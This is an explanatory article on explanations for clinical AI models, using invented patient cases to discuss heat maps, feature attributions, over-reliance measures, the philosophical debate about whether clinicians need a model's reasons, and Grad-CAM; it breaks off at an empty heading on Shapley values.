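# Explanations of medical AI and the clinician's own judgement

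## Prediction models, explanations and clinician autonomy

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses recorded facts about a patient to estimate something the clinician cannot yet see, such as whether a mole is malignant, a tumour will return or an infection is turning into sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Hospitals usually build these models into a clinical decision support system, software that displays advice on the screens where staff already read notes and order tests. Many of these systems show an explanation beside the estimate. The explanation is meant to let a doctor or nurse judge the advice instead of having only a number to obey or ignore, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing.

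### From patient record to risk score

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 71 and had bowel surgery two days ago. Her temperature is 38.4 °C, her heart rate 112, her breathing rate 24 a minute, and her blood pressure is normal. Her blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, is 2.9 mmol/L. From these readings, the ward's model estimates a 34 per cent chance of sepsis within twelve hours. If the model is well calibrated, about 34 of every 100 patients with that score will develop sepsis in that time. The hospital has set its alarm at 20 per cent, so the doctor on call gets an alert. She can take blood cultures and start antibiotics now, or she can wait, since surgery alone often causes a fever and a fast pulse.

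The output of early medical programs was easy to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s research system for blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that had led to a diagnosis. A deep neural network has no such rules. It passes the input through layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. A layer turns its input x into f(Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts these weights, often millions of them, until the outputs fit the outcomes in past records. Usually no single weight stands for "fever" or "leaking bowel". An engineer could print every multiplication behind Mrs Hale's 0.34, but the printout would not help the doctor understand the number.

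The correlations in a prediction model's weights may be sound or accidental. In *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, Funer and Wiesing (2024) point out that some are too complex for anyone to check for plausibility, and that the model cannot take into account anything the training records left out.

### What the doctor might see

Suppose the model also uses Mrs Hale's chest X-ray. A heat map would colour the base of the right lung red to show that this region influenced the output most. The map shows only the location, so the doctor still has to work out whether the red patch reflects fluid, a collapsed segment or the edge of a tube.

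A feature attribution lists how much each input contributed to a prediction. Starting from the ward's average risk of 4 per cent, it might add 11 points for lactate, 8 for breathing rate, 6 for heart rate, 5 for temperature, 3 for recent surgery and 2 for age, then subtract 5 for normal blood pressure, giving a predicted risk of 34 per cent. The doctor can compare the list with her own sense of what matters in a patient who has just had surgery.

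The screen could instead show past cases, such as the five patients whose records are most similar to Mrs Hale's. Three developed sepsis and two had a fever that settled by itself. The clinician can open their notes, but she did not choose the measure of similarity used to select these patients.

With a written explanation, she reads a few sentences generated by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. They state that lactate and breathing rate have both risen since the operation, and that this pattern raises concern about a leak in a patient with a new join in the bowel. The explanation reads like a colleague's note, and it introduces a diagnosis, the leak, that the risk model never calculated.

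All of these are usually post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained. An intrinsically interpretable model does not need a separate explanation, because a person can follow its calculation. For Mrs Hale, it might be a score sheet that gives 2 points for lactate above 2, 2 for a breathing rate above 22, 1 for a heart rate above 110, 1 for a temperature above 38, and 3 for low blood pressure. She has all of these except low blood pressure, so she scores 6, which a chart beside the sheet converts to a risk of 31 per cent. The doctor can redo the sum on paper and dispute any line of it.

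A post-hoc explanation can be plausible (convincing to its reader) without being faithful (accurate about what produced the output). For example, the network's score might rise mainly because somebody ordered a lactate test at three in the morning, which staff tend to do when a patient worries them. The entry "lactate, 11 points" would look the same as if the value itself had mattered, and the written paragraph would still be about the bowel. Both would be plausible, and the doctor could not tell from the screen that they misdescribed the calculation. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, argues that an explanation of a model's behaviour is not enough unless it is also accurate.

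### Two senses of clinician autonomy

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues make the usual case for explanations in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020). They argue that a visualisation or a rationale in ordinary language lets physicians assess an output critically and adapt it to the patient, instead of having to trust it. This is an argument about clinician autonomy, a term with two different meanings.

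Clinician autonomy involves both authority and judgement. Mrs Hale's doctor has the authority to withhold antibiotics despite the alert, and she exercises her own judgement when she weighs the reasons for her decision herself. A clinician can have either without the other. A trainee who must carry out a consultant's order may see exactly why it is mistaken but lack the authority to refuse, while a doctor who is free to dismiss every alert may accept each one unread, without using her own judgement. Recommendations for hospitals often fail to separate the two. The survey report *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* calls for AI recommendations to remain "advisory, understandable, and easily overridable", where "understandable" concerns judgement and the other two terms concern authority.

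Funer and Wiesing separate the individual physician's autonomy from that of the medical profession, which sets its own standards. In their view, society grants individual physicians professional autonomy because a doctor with discretion can fit treatment to the particular patient, so a technology that served the patient's well-being and wishes better could justify limiting it. They also name three conditions for exercising this autonomy: information about the technology's advice, the competence to use that information with the patient, and voluntariness, meaning that no institution pressures the doctor to comply. An explanation can supply some of the information, but not the competence, or the time that an understaffed ward lacks.

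Empirical researchers have used a broader concept of autonomy. Grosser, Düvel and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, found no agreed definition in the literature and used a model from Schulz and Harrison's 1986 comparison of West Germany, Great Britain and the United States. The model divides physician autonomy into seven components, four clinical and three social or economic. Grosser and colleagues used it to sort the results of seven qualitative studies of AI, most of which had shown physicians descriptions of imagined systems.

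| Component | Examples of limits on it | Effects of AI that the seven studies raised |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of patients (clinical) | Rules assigning patients by area, specialty or insurance | None |
| Control over diagnosis and treatment (clinical) | Budgets, compulsory protocols | Greater certainty; loss of the final say or of expertise |
| Control over evaluation of care (clinical) | Peer review, audit | Liability for disagreeing with a system; systems used as auditors |
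| Control over other professionals (clinical) | Limits on directing other staff | Gain or loss of status; pressure from peers to adopt AI |
| Choice of specialty and location (social or economic) | Market and educational restrictions | Replacement of some specialties |
| Control over earnings (social or economic) | Fee schedules, salaries | None |
| Control over the nature and volume of tasks (social or economic) | Hierarchy, contracts | Less routine work; extra time for data entry and correcting errors |

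Nearly every row is about authority. Judgement is included indirectly, under diagnosis and treatment, because a physician who has lost a skill has fewer options. One disagreement in the review shows how much depends on which sense of autonomy is meant. Participants in one study counted better adherence to guidelines as a benefit of AI, while Grosser and colleagues observe that, on a close reading of Schulz and Harrison, strict adherence reduces a physician's control. After using the model in interviews, Grosser (2026) concedes in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* that it may not match what physicians themselves mean by autonomy.

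An explanation can support a clinician's autonomy in one sense, her authority to decide, and harm it in the other, her own weighing of the evidence. Suppose Mrs Hale's doctor is given the paragraph about a possible leak. She can cite it if the surgeon asks why she acted, which slightly strengthens her standing as the person who decides. But the paragraph is fluent and it is four in the morning, so she prescribes antibiotics without examining the patient's abdomen, having weighed almost none of the evidence herself.

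An explanation can also improve a clinician's understanding of a case while leaving her less free to act on it. A faithful list of the factors behind an alert might sharpen her thinking, but because those factors are now on record, the hospital's managers might require a written answer to each of them before anyone overrides the alert. Funer and Wiesing warn that even without such a rule, fear of the legal consequences may turn recommendations into "quasi-commands" unless the law protects physicians who deviate from them.

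### Turning autonomy into something measurable

Because researchers cannot directly observe how a doctor weighs reasons, they give her advice they already know to be right or wrong and record what she does with it. They usually do this in a vignette experiment, where clinicians judge written or pictured cases instead of treating patients. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, but a doctor may also check carefully and still miss the error.

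Suppose two groups of doctors judge the same 200 invented cases. The model's advice, "sepsis" or "no sepsis", is right in 160 and wrong in 40. One group sees the advice alone, and the other also sees an explanation.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (160 cases) | Correct decision: 124 without explanation, 144 with | Under-reliance: 36 without explanation, 16 with |
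| Advice wrong (40 cases) | Over-reliance: 10 without explanation, 30 with | Correct decision: 30 without explanation, 10 with |

Without the explanation the doctors decide correctly in 124 + 30 = 154 cases, and with it in 144 + 10 = 154. Accuracy is 77 per cent both times, and a study that reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanation made no difference. In fact over-reliance has gone from 25 to 75 per cent of the wrong recommendations. The average hides this because wrong advice is the rarer kind. If p is the share of advice that is right, U the rate of under-reliance and O the rate of over-reliance, then

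accuracy = p(1 − U) + (1 − p)(1 − O).

When p is 0.8, a fall of 12.5 points in U cancels a rise of 50 points in O. This balance depends on how often the model is right. If the model moved to a hospital where it was right only 60 per cent of the time, and the doctors' habits stayed the same, their accuracy would be 76.5 per cent without the explanation and 64 per cent with it. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, the explanation would look like a clear success.

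With real specialists too, an overall gain in accuracy can hide a loss in the cases where the AI is wrong. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists rate 24 skin lesions each on a slider from benign to malignant. The dermatologists then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers had made 5 of the AI's 24 ratings wrong. Across all 5,352 decisions, accuracy rose by one percentage point after the dermatologists saw the AI's rating. It rose by three points where the advice was right and fell by seven where it was wrong.

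Their counts also show that the simple two-by-two table can overstate over-reliance. After wrong advice, the dermatologists ended with a wrong answer in 625 of 1,115 cases, but in 543 of those 625 they had already been wrong before they saw the advice (the scoring treated undecided answers near the middle of the slider as wrong). The advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 82 cases.

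To tell whether AI advice changed a clinician's answer or merely agreed with it, a study has to record the clinician's unaided answer first. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, defines two ratios based on that first answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that people correct after right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of initially correct answers that they keep despite wrong advice. Küper and colleagues report 10 per cent and 86 per cent respectively, so these specialists mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. The two-step design may encourage this because people commit to an answer before they see the advice, whereas Mrs Hale's doctor gets the alert first.

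Explanations can raise one of the two ratios while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples switched to right advice more often than those who saw only feature-based explanations. They also resisted wrong advice between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent less often than participants with no explanation. A single combined score can hide this trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on adherence did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Where right advice outnumbers wrong, a general increase in agreement will raise such a score even if nobody gets better at spotting errors.

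Asking clinicians how much they trust a system does not replace recording what they do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment with mostly nurses, participants reported lower average trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. Much of the research on measurement used participants with no clinical training. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments across many fields, 20 of which recruited lay people or crowd workers. Accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 studies, while 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance.

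Two further measures can detect effects that counts of followed and rejected advice miss. The first is how well doctors' confidence matches their accuracy. If doctors are right in 77 per cent of cases and feel 80 per cent sure on average, their confidence is about right. If an explanation raises their confidence to 92 per cent without improving their accuracy, they will have less reason to order the test that would reveal a mistake. The second measure is performance without the tool, ideally tested before a hospital introduces it and again after months of use. Only this comparison can reveal deskilling, the loss of an ability a clinician once had. Trainees who never acquire the ability, a problem called never-skilling, have no earlier performance to compare with, so researchers need a group of trainees who learned without the tool.

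These measures reflect a clinician's own judgement only indirectly. A clinician can reasonably follow a model that is right 95 times in 100, but researchers will still record over-reliance in the other five cases. A doctor who distrusts all software will reject every wrong recommendation without having thought about any of them. The measures also barely capture a clinician's authority to override the model, because everyone in a vignette experiment can reject its advice without consequence. On a ward, an override may require a written justification and a call to the consultant.

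## The philosophical dispute over whether doctors need a model's reasons

When a hospital asks a doctor to justify in writing her decision to override a model, she has to weigh her reasons against the model's advice. That is hard if she does not know what the advice is based on. Philosophers and ethicists disagree about whether this means she needs an explanation. Some argue that nobody can judge advice responsibly without knowing the reasons behind it. Others argue that a good record of accuracy is enough, and that the explanations now available may do more harm than good. Both sides rely on several factual claims that studies could test.

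### A doctor and a model disagree about one patient

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe an invented case they drafted with clinical experts. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in one of the lung's minor arteries. Untreated embolisms can be fatal, but anticoagulants (blood thinners) can cause serious bleeding. The evidence on treating clots this small is mixed, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

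PE-TER is an imaginary system that recommends treatments for embolism. The hospital's staff have used it for over five years, and validation has shown that it performs about as well as clinicians. For this patient, it recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient seems stable to her and is worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them. Pozzi and colleagues call this a disagreement only in the sense that the output differs from the course the doctor prefers, without suggesting that PE-TER holds beliefs.

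### Responsibility and the duty to give reasons

The argument from responsibility starts from what Dr Parker owes to the people who may question her decision.

1. A doctor who answers for a decision must be able to give her reasons for it (a moral claim).
2. If an unexplained output helped to settle the decision, she cannot give all of those reasons (partly empirical: researchers could ask doctors to account for decisions they made with and without an explanation).
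3. So she needs the model's reasons before she acts on its output.

*What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* holds that doctors should be able to trace the steps of a diagnosis, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* adds that professional guidance keeps clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI, a rule that is harder to defend ethically when they have no realistic way to question the output. According to Funer and Wiesing, Amann and colleagues conclude that there is a duty to explain wherever an explanation is possible. They argue that withholding one deliberately undermines the physician's ability to catch patients whom the model has misclassified.

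How far the argument reaches depends on what counts as a reason. If Dr Parker gives the full dose and the patient bleeds, she can tell the family that PE-TER had performed as well as experienced clinicians for five years. Medicine accepts reasons of this kind. Funer and Wiesing point out that since the rise of evidence-based medicine, doctors have cared more about what works than why. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make a similar point about MRI scanners: doctors are responsible for their use of the scanners, including the mistakes, even though they can't fully explain how the scanners work. If the second premise means that a doctor must know the model's inner mechanism, it holds software to a stricter standard than scanners.

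But a scanner produces an image that a doctor then interprets, while PE-TER's output is already a recommendation. If Dr Parker follows it against her own reading of the case, the family will want to know why someone with a history of bleeding received the full dose. She can't answer them by citing PE-TER's general record. Funer and Wiesing accept that doctors need not understand the origin of every recommendation, but they think explanatory knowledge can help rule out errors that affect the group a patient belongs to. To act responsibly, then, Dr Parker seems to need enough information to say why the advice does or does not suit this patient, which is less than the model's full reasoning.

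The appeal to physician autonomy has a similar limit. Funer and Wiesing treat a doctor's discretion as a means to the patient's good, so they hold that she has no right to ignore a system that demonstrably leads to better decisions for patients. They also hold that she may, and sometimes must, reject a particular recommendation if she has arguments that it is wrong for the case at hand. On this view, an explanation is worth having if it helps her find such arguments, and whether it does is an empirical question.

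### Settling a disagreement without the model's reasons

A second argument concerns rationality. It would apply even if nobody ever held Dr Parker to account.

1. To settle a disagreement rationally, a doctor must compare either the grounds of the two judgements or their reliability in this case (a claim about rationality).
2. An unexplained output does not show its grounds (true by definition).
3. She cannot compare reliability either, because a model's confidence score and her own feeling of certainty may not mean the same thing (empirical: researchers can check both against outcomes).
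4. So she can only defer to the model or ignore it, and in neither case has she weighed the evidence.

Funer's *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) connects such cases to what the philosopher Alvin Goldman called the novice/two-expert problem, in which a layperson hears two experts contradict each other and lacks the knowledge to choose between them. Dr Parker's position is unusual because she is one of the two experts and also a novice about how the other works. Some philosophers hold that equals who disagree should each move towards the other's view, and others hold that each may stand firm. Neither rule helps Dr Parker unless she knows whether PE-TER is her equal on this kind of patient.

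Bjerring and Busch, quoted by Pozzi and colleagues, hold that a doctor's duties as a knower require her to align her verdict with that of a superior system, though they worry that this violates patient-centred medicine. Kempt and Nagel propose that any conflict between doctor and model over a diagnosis should trigger a second opinion from another physician. Pozzi and colleagues reply that there may not be time for one when a patient has an embolism, and that the second physician might recommend a third treatment. The two doctors could discuss their reasons with each other, but not with the model, PE-TER.

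*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes another way to resolve the conflict, a "peer model" in which the hospital adds the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescales the result. Suppose PE-TER's output amounts to an 80 per cent chance that the full dose is better for this patient and a 20 per cent chance that monitoring is, while Dr Parker would put the chances at 30 and 70 per cent. The sums are 110 and 90, which rescale to 55 and 45 per cent, narrowly favouring the full dose. The method treats the two judgements as equally good and takes no account of whether they are based on the same facts.

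That omission can reverse the decision. Start again from PE-TER's 80 per cent, which is odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the full dose. Suppose that among otherwise similar patients, a history of gut bleeding is six times as common in those who do better with monitoring as in those who do better on the full dose. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio compares how common the new fact is in the two groups. If PE-TER's calculation left out the bleeding, the ratio is 1/6. The odds fall to 4 to 6, or a 40 per cent chance that the full dose is better, and Dr Parker should monitor. If the calculation already took full account of the bleeding, the ratio is 1, the chance stays at 80 per cent, and her objection counts the same fact twice. The right decision therefore depends on something she can learn only by finding out how PE-TER arrived at its output.

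This supports the argument from disagreement but narrows its conclusion. Dr Parker needs to know only whether the model took the bleeding into account, and how heavily, rather than everything that went into the recommendation. If PE-TER does not use bleeding history, she could learn that from a list of inputs in the manual. If it does, she needs the weight it carried for this patient, which is what a feature attribution is supposed to report. But if an unfaithful attribution showed a weight of zero, she would move from 80 per cent to 40 even though her reasoning was sound.

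Pozzi and colleagues also deny that deferring and ignoring are the only options. A doctor can suspend judgement, repeat a test, look for more evidence or adjust a dose. Dr Parker might give PE-TER's output some weight by choosing a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. The fourth step of the argument is therefore false as it stands. But a short course could be unwise if this patient's clot needs either the full treatment or none, because it could expose the patient to bleeding without enough protection.

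Pozzi and colleagues advise doctors to respond according to the source of the disagreement. PE-TER may lack evidence that Dr Parker has, such as how well the patient looks, or it may weigh the same evidence differently. The conflict may also be about values, since avoiding another clot and avoiding a bleed are both ways of being cautious. To tell these apart, Dr Parker has to know something about what went into the output, so the proposal reduces the need for an explanation but doesn't remove it. Pozzi and colleagues accept that what went into the output becomes harder to see as systems use more kinds of evidence.

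Disagreeing with a model may also be harder for doctors than the arguments assume. Funer and Wiesing cite a claim from fields outside healthcare that people who challenge an AI recommendation often have to produce far more and better evidence than went into the recommendation. A hospital could test this by comparing the paperwork it requires for overriding a recommendation with the paperwork for following one. Wrongly overriding a system can also be dangerous. Pozzi and colleagues mention the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people suffered serious injuries after staff overruled a computerised safety system. They concede that researchers have hardly studied the equivalent harm in medicine.

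### Reliability in place of reasons

Opponents of requiring explanations often start from the history of drugs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues for putting accuracy ahead of explainability because medicine already uses treatments whose mechanism is unknown.

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that nobody fully understands, provided there is good evidence that they work (a moral claim about accepted practice).
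2. A validated model resembles such a treatment in the ways that matter (partly empirical: studies can check whether its accuracy lasts and carries over to other hospitals).
3. So validated accuracy is enough to justify using the model.

Durán and Jongsma offer a theory of why accuracy could be enough. They call it computational reliabilism, and it locates the justification for believing an output in the process that produced it. If the process yields trustworthy results most of the time, a doctor is justified in believing the next one, even if nobody can follow the calculation. In symbols, roughly,

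P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier success by luck).

Four kinds of evidence indicate that a process is reliable. Developers verify the program's solutions against known ones and validate its results against real data. They also test its robustness, to learn whether a result reflects the core of the model or incidental details of how it was built. The third kind is the record of past implementations, both successful and failed, and the fourth is the judgement of experts in the field. If there were such evidence for a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, staff would be justified in believing that a given dose is right.

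Durán and Jongsma also object to explanations themselves, because the method that explains a black-box model is another algorithm, which the doctor understands no better than the model. A heat map may lead her to believe she understands the output, but to justify that belief she would need an explanation of the method that produced the map, and so on. Their own theory offers a way to stop this regress. If reliability can justify trust in an opaque model, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation method, provided tests show that the method is usually faithful to the model. Whether any current method passes such tests is a technical question.

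Durán and Jongsma argue that computational reliabilism justifies beliefs but not actions. They give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would start antibiotics at once to keep the baby safe. Others would wait for symptoms for the same reason, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the estimate. Similarly, Dr Parker could believe that PE-TER has estimated the danger of the clot correctly and still decide to withhold the drug from a patient who dreads bleeding.

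*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) questions the comparison between black-box models and drugs. Doctors used aspirin long before they understood it, but its mechanism stays constant, whereas many models change as new data come in. Even a fixed model can go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine a cancer model that has correctly learned to expect severe disease in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, and the model now overestimates the danger for patients who live there. Some of them have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. Nobody notices, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would expose the error. An explanation that showed how much the postcode affected the prediction might at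 least raise suspicion, if it were faithful to the model and somebody knew about the factory.

They also find a tension in the theory, because Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency but elsewhere call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that many of their critics doubted that the theory was a good alternative to transparency.

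A more basic problem for reliability is that Dr Parker is treating one person. Suppose that in a validation study of 1,000 patients, PE-TER recommended the best option for 900. Only 50 of the 1,000 had both kidney disease and past bleeding, like her patient, and PE-TER was right for 30 of those. Its accuracy is then 90 per cent overall but 60 per cent for patients like hers, and she cannot tell from the overall figure that her patient may be an exception.

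Defenders of reliability can answer that the remedy is better validation, with separate figures for such groups. That would help Dr Parker more directly than an explanation, because a feature attribution cannot show her how often the model is wrong. But the figures become less precise as the groups get smaller. With 50 patients, a measured accuracy of 60 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy of about 46 to 74 per cent. And no study will contain a group defined by everything Dr Parker has noticed about this patient. She therefore has to reason about the case herself, and a faithful account of what the model used would give her information to work with.

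Another question is who holds the evidence of reliability. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* examines what justifies a physician's belief that a sepsis model is trustworthy. On a strict reliabilist view, the facts about PE-TER could justify Dr Parker's belief even if she has never seen the validation study. That might satisfy an epistemologist, but it would not help her answer the family. A hospital that relies on this argument should at least give its doctors the validation figures.

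### When an explanation reassures falsely

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam went further in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), arguing that current explainability methods cannot justify an individual decision and may give false reassurance.

1. An explanation justifies relying on a particular output only if it is faithful for that output (a conceptual claim).
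2. Current post-hoc methods often fail to meet this condition (empirical: engineers can change a model or its input and see whether the explanation changes accordingly).
3. Plausible explanations make doctors more confident all the same (empirical: experimenters can show doctors wrong advice with and without an explanation).
4. So hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead of explanations.

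In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Ghassemi, try to prove the second premise by logic. They argue that a post-hoc method builds a simpler stand-in for the model. If the stand-in matched the model completely, the model would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. Since it does not match, it is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument assumes that an account must match the whole model to be useful. Dr Parker's question was narrower, and an incomplete account could still be right about how much weight the model gave the bleeding. How often such accounts are right has to be measured. Models built to be readable avoid the dilemma because their calculation is their explanation, which is why Cynthia Rudin recommends them for high-stakes decisions.

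Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing post-hoc explanation with verification, in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This would help a hospital decide whether to buy PE-TER, but it would help Dr Parker much less, because Dr Parker has to choose a treatment before there is any outcome to check.

The two sides contradict each other most clearly on the premise about confidence. Both fear that doctors will accept wrong advice, but they expect opposite causes. Durán and Jongsma, like Ghassemi and her co-authors, suspect that an attractive explanation leads doctors to trust advice more than they should. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* suggests that the lack of an explanation can do the same, because clinicians cannot check what the advice is based on and may take an unexplained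 number to be especially objective. It cites a study in which expert pathologists under time pressure overturned their own correct assessments in favour of wrong AI cues. The study shows automation bias, but it did not compare explained with unexplained advice, so it cannot show that opacity was the cause.

Véliz and colleagues rightly call it an open empirical question whether black-box models make complacency more or less likely. The answer may depend on the kind of explanation. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the system presents them and how clinicians interpret them. If so, the argument from false reassurance may succeed against only some designs, and neither a general duty to explain nor a general rejection of explanations would follow.

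### Do human experts meet the same standard?

A radiologist who recognises a tumour at a glance often cannot say how she recognised it. If asked, she may cite the irregular border when something else caught her eye. A doctor's stated reasons can therefore misrepresent how she reached a decision, just as a heat map can misrepresent how a model reached its output, yet doctors still rely on each other. In *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) ask whether it is fair to hold medical AI to a higher standard than doctors. Durán and Jongsma side with Zerilli and colleagues, who reject both the higher standard and the assumption that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions.

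*When the Algorithm Speaks First* grants that medicine has always depended on experts whose reasoning their colleagues cannot fully inspect. It discusses Bearman and Ajjawi, who conclude from this that trying to see inside the black box is misguided and that students should learn to work with opacity. But the paper argues that in clinical diagnosis a colleague's opacity differs from a model's, among other things in how far each can be questioned and held accountable. Kempt and Nagel similarly argue that two physicians can improve each other's judgement by sharing reasons and can share responsibility for the result, while a physician and a model can do neither as equals.

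If a blood specialist recommended the full dose by phone, Dr Parker could mention the earlier bleeding, and the specialist would either change her mind or explain why the clot matters more. Her reasons might not be the ones that first led her to recommend the dose, but Dr Parker could still check them against the patient, and the specialist would have to defend her advice if it turned out badly. The value of the conversation therefore does not depend entirely on whether her explanation is faithful.

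The comparison sometimes favours PE-TER. Dr Parker could run it again without the bleeding history to see whether the recommendation changes, but nobody can run that test on a specialist who already knows about the bleeding. The hospital may also have measured PE-TER's accuracy on thousands of patients and the specialist's on none. A fair standard would give weight to both kinds of evidence and require better records of how often human advisers are right. Unlike a specialist, however, PE-TER cannot take responsibility for anything. That difference supports keeping a doctor in charge of the decision, but it does not show that a heat map helps her make it.

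### Combining validation with explanation

Some newer proposals try to avoid choosing between reliability and reasons. In the 2025 conference paper *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, Gerdes accepts that post-hoc explanations are only approximate, but argues that they can still support the autonomy of doctors and patients if developers also validate the model as rigorously as a randomised trial tests a drug. Citing Lorenzini and colleagues, she warns that giving no explanation risks double paternalism, in which the doctor follows a model without understanding it and the patient follows the doctor.

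Gerdes's proposal depends on validation making up for what an explanation leaves out, which is plausible for the model's outputs. But a trial of the outputs doesn't measure the accuracy of the explanations, and a wrong explanation can cause harm when the model is right by persuading the doctor to override it. If PE-TER was correct to recommend the full dose, but the attribution falsely showed that the model had given the bleeding no weight, Dr Parker would monitor a patient who needed treatment. To settle the matter, a trial would have to compare doctors using the model with explanations to doctors using the model without them.

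Lawyers have instead looked for a procedure for handling conflicts between doctor and model. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* doubts that post-hoc tools will always resolve these conflicts and calls for such a procedure. Letting an algorithm decide would be fast and consistent but could miss the patient's circumstances. A second physician would consider those circumstances but would need time and add another subjective view. Sharing the decision with the patient respects the patient's wishes, but it is unreasonable to ask patients to choose between two authorities they cannot assess. The choice among these options would depend on the clinical context. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol for all disagreements because the sources of disagreement vary too much and doctor and model may both be wrong.

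That last possibility also arises when the clinician and the model agree. Anyone who requires reasons only in cases of conflict assumes that agreement is safe. Pozzi and colleagues borrow the term "false confirmation" from Rosenbacke and colleagues for cases in which a clinician and a model make the same mistake and their agreement makes the clinician more confident. Suppose Dr Parker had also favoured the full dose because she overlooked the bleeding in the notes, and PE-TER's calculation had left it out as well. The matching recommendation would have given her no reason to look again. A faithful list of the model's factors might have prompted her to notice that the bleeding was missing, if she had read it despite already being sure of her decision.

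## Technical tests of explanations added after the fact

A list of PE-TER's factors could have alerted Dr Parker to the missing bleeding history only if it was faithful to PE-TER's calculation. Engineers can test whether it is faithful without a doctor, but what they should look for depends on how the software builds the explanation.

### How Grad-CAM produces a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes the method behind many medical heat maps. The method works on convolutional networks, image models that slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly each part of the picture matches the filter's pattern. Grad-CAM usually uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, because the layers after it discard information about position. In two of the networks the paper discusses, these grids have 14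 × 14 cells.

Suppose a network has examined Mrs Hale's chest X-ray for pneumonia. Grad-CAM then produces its map in five steps.

1. It takes the network's raw score for pneumonia, y, before the conversion to a probability.
2. For every cell (i, j) of every feature map A_k, it calculates the gradient ∂y/∂A_k(i, j), which is how fast the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over all Z cells of a feature map to get one weight for that map: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).
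4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k), where ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0.
5. It stretches the grid L to the size of the X-ray and colours the highest values red.

If there were only two feature maps, weighted 0.5 and −0.2, with values of 4 and 1 at the base of the right lung, the total there would be 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and Grad-CAM would colour the area red. At the left shoulder, values of 1 and 5 would give 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5. Grad-CAM would replace that with zero and leave the shoulder uncoloured.

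Each of these steps loses information. Because a feature map gets a single weight, a pattern that raises the score at the lung base and lowers it near the shoulder counts the same in both places. Replacing negative totals with zero hides whatever counted against pneumonia. The grid is also coarse. On an image of a chest 35 centimetres wide, each of the 14 columns covers 2.5 centimetres, which is wider than many lung nodules.

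Occlusion, a slower method, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the model's score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps looked very similar to occlusion maps and took far less computing. The similarity is some evidence that Grad-CAM's maps are faithful to the model, since occlusion measures the model's response directly, although partly covered X-rays are unlike the images it was trained on.

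### How Shapley values divide a prediction

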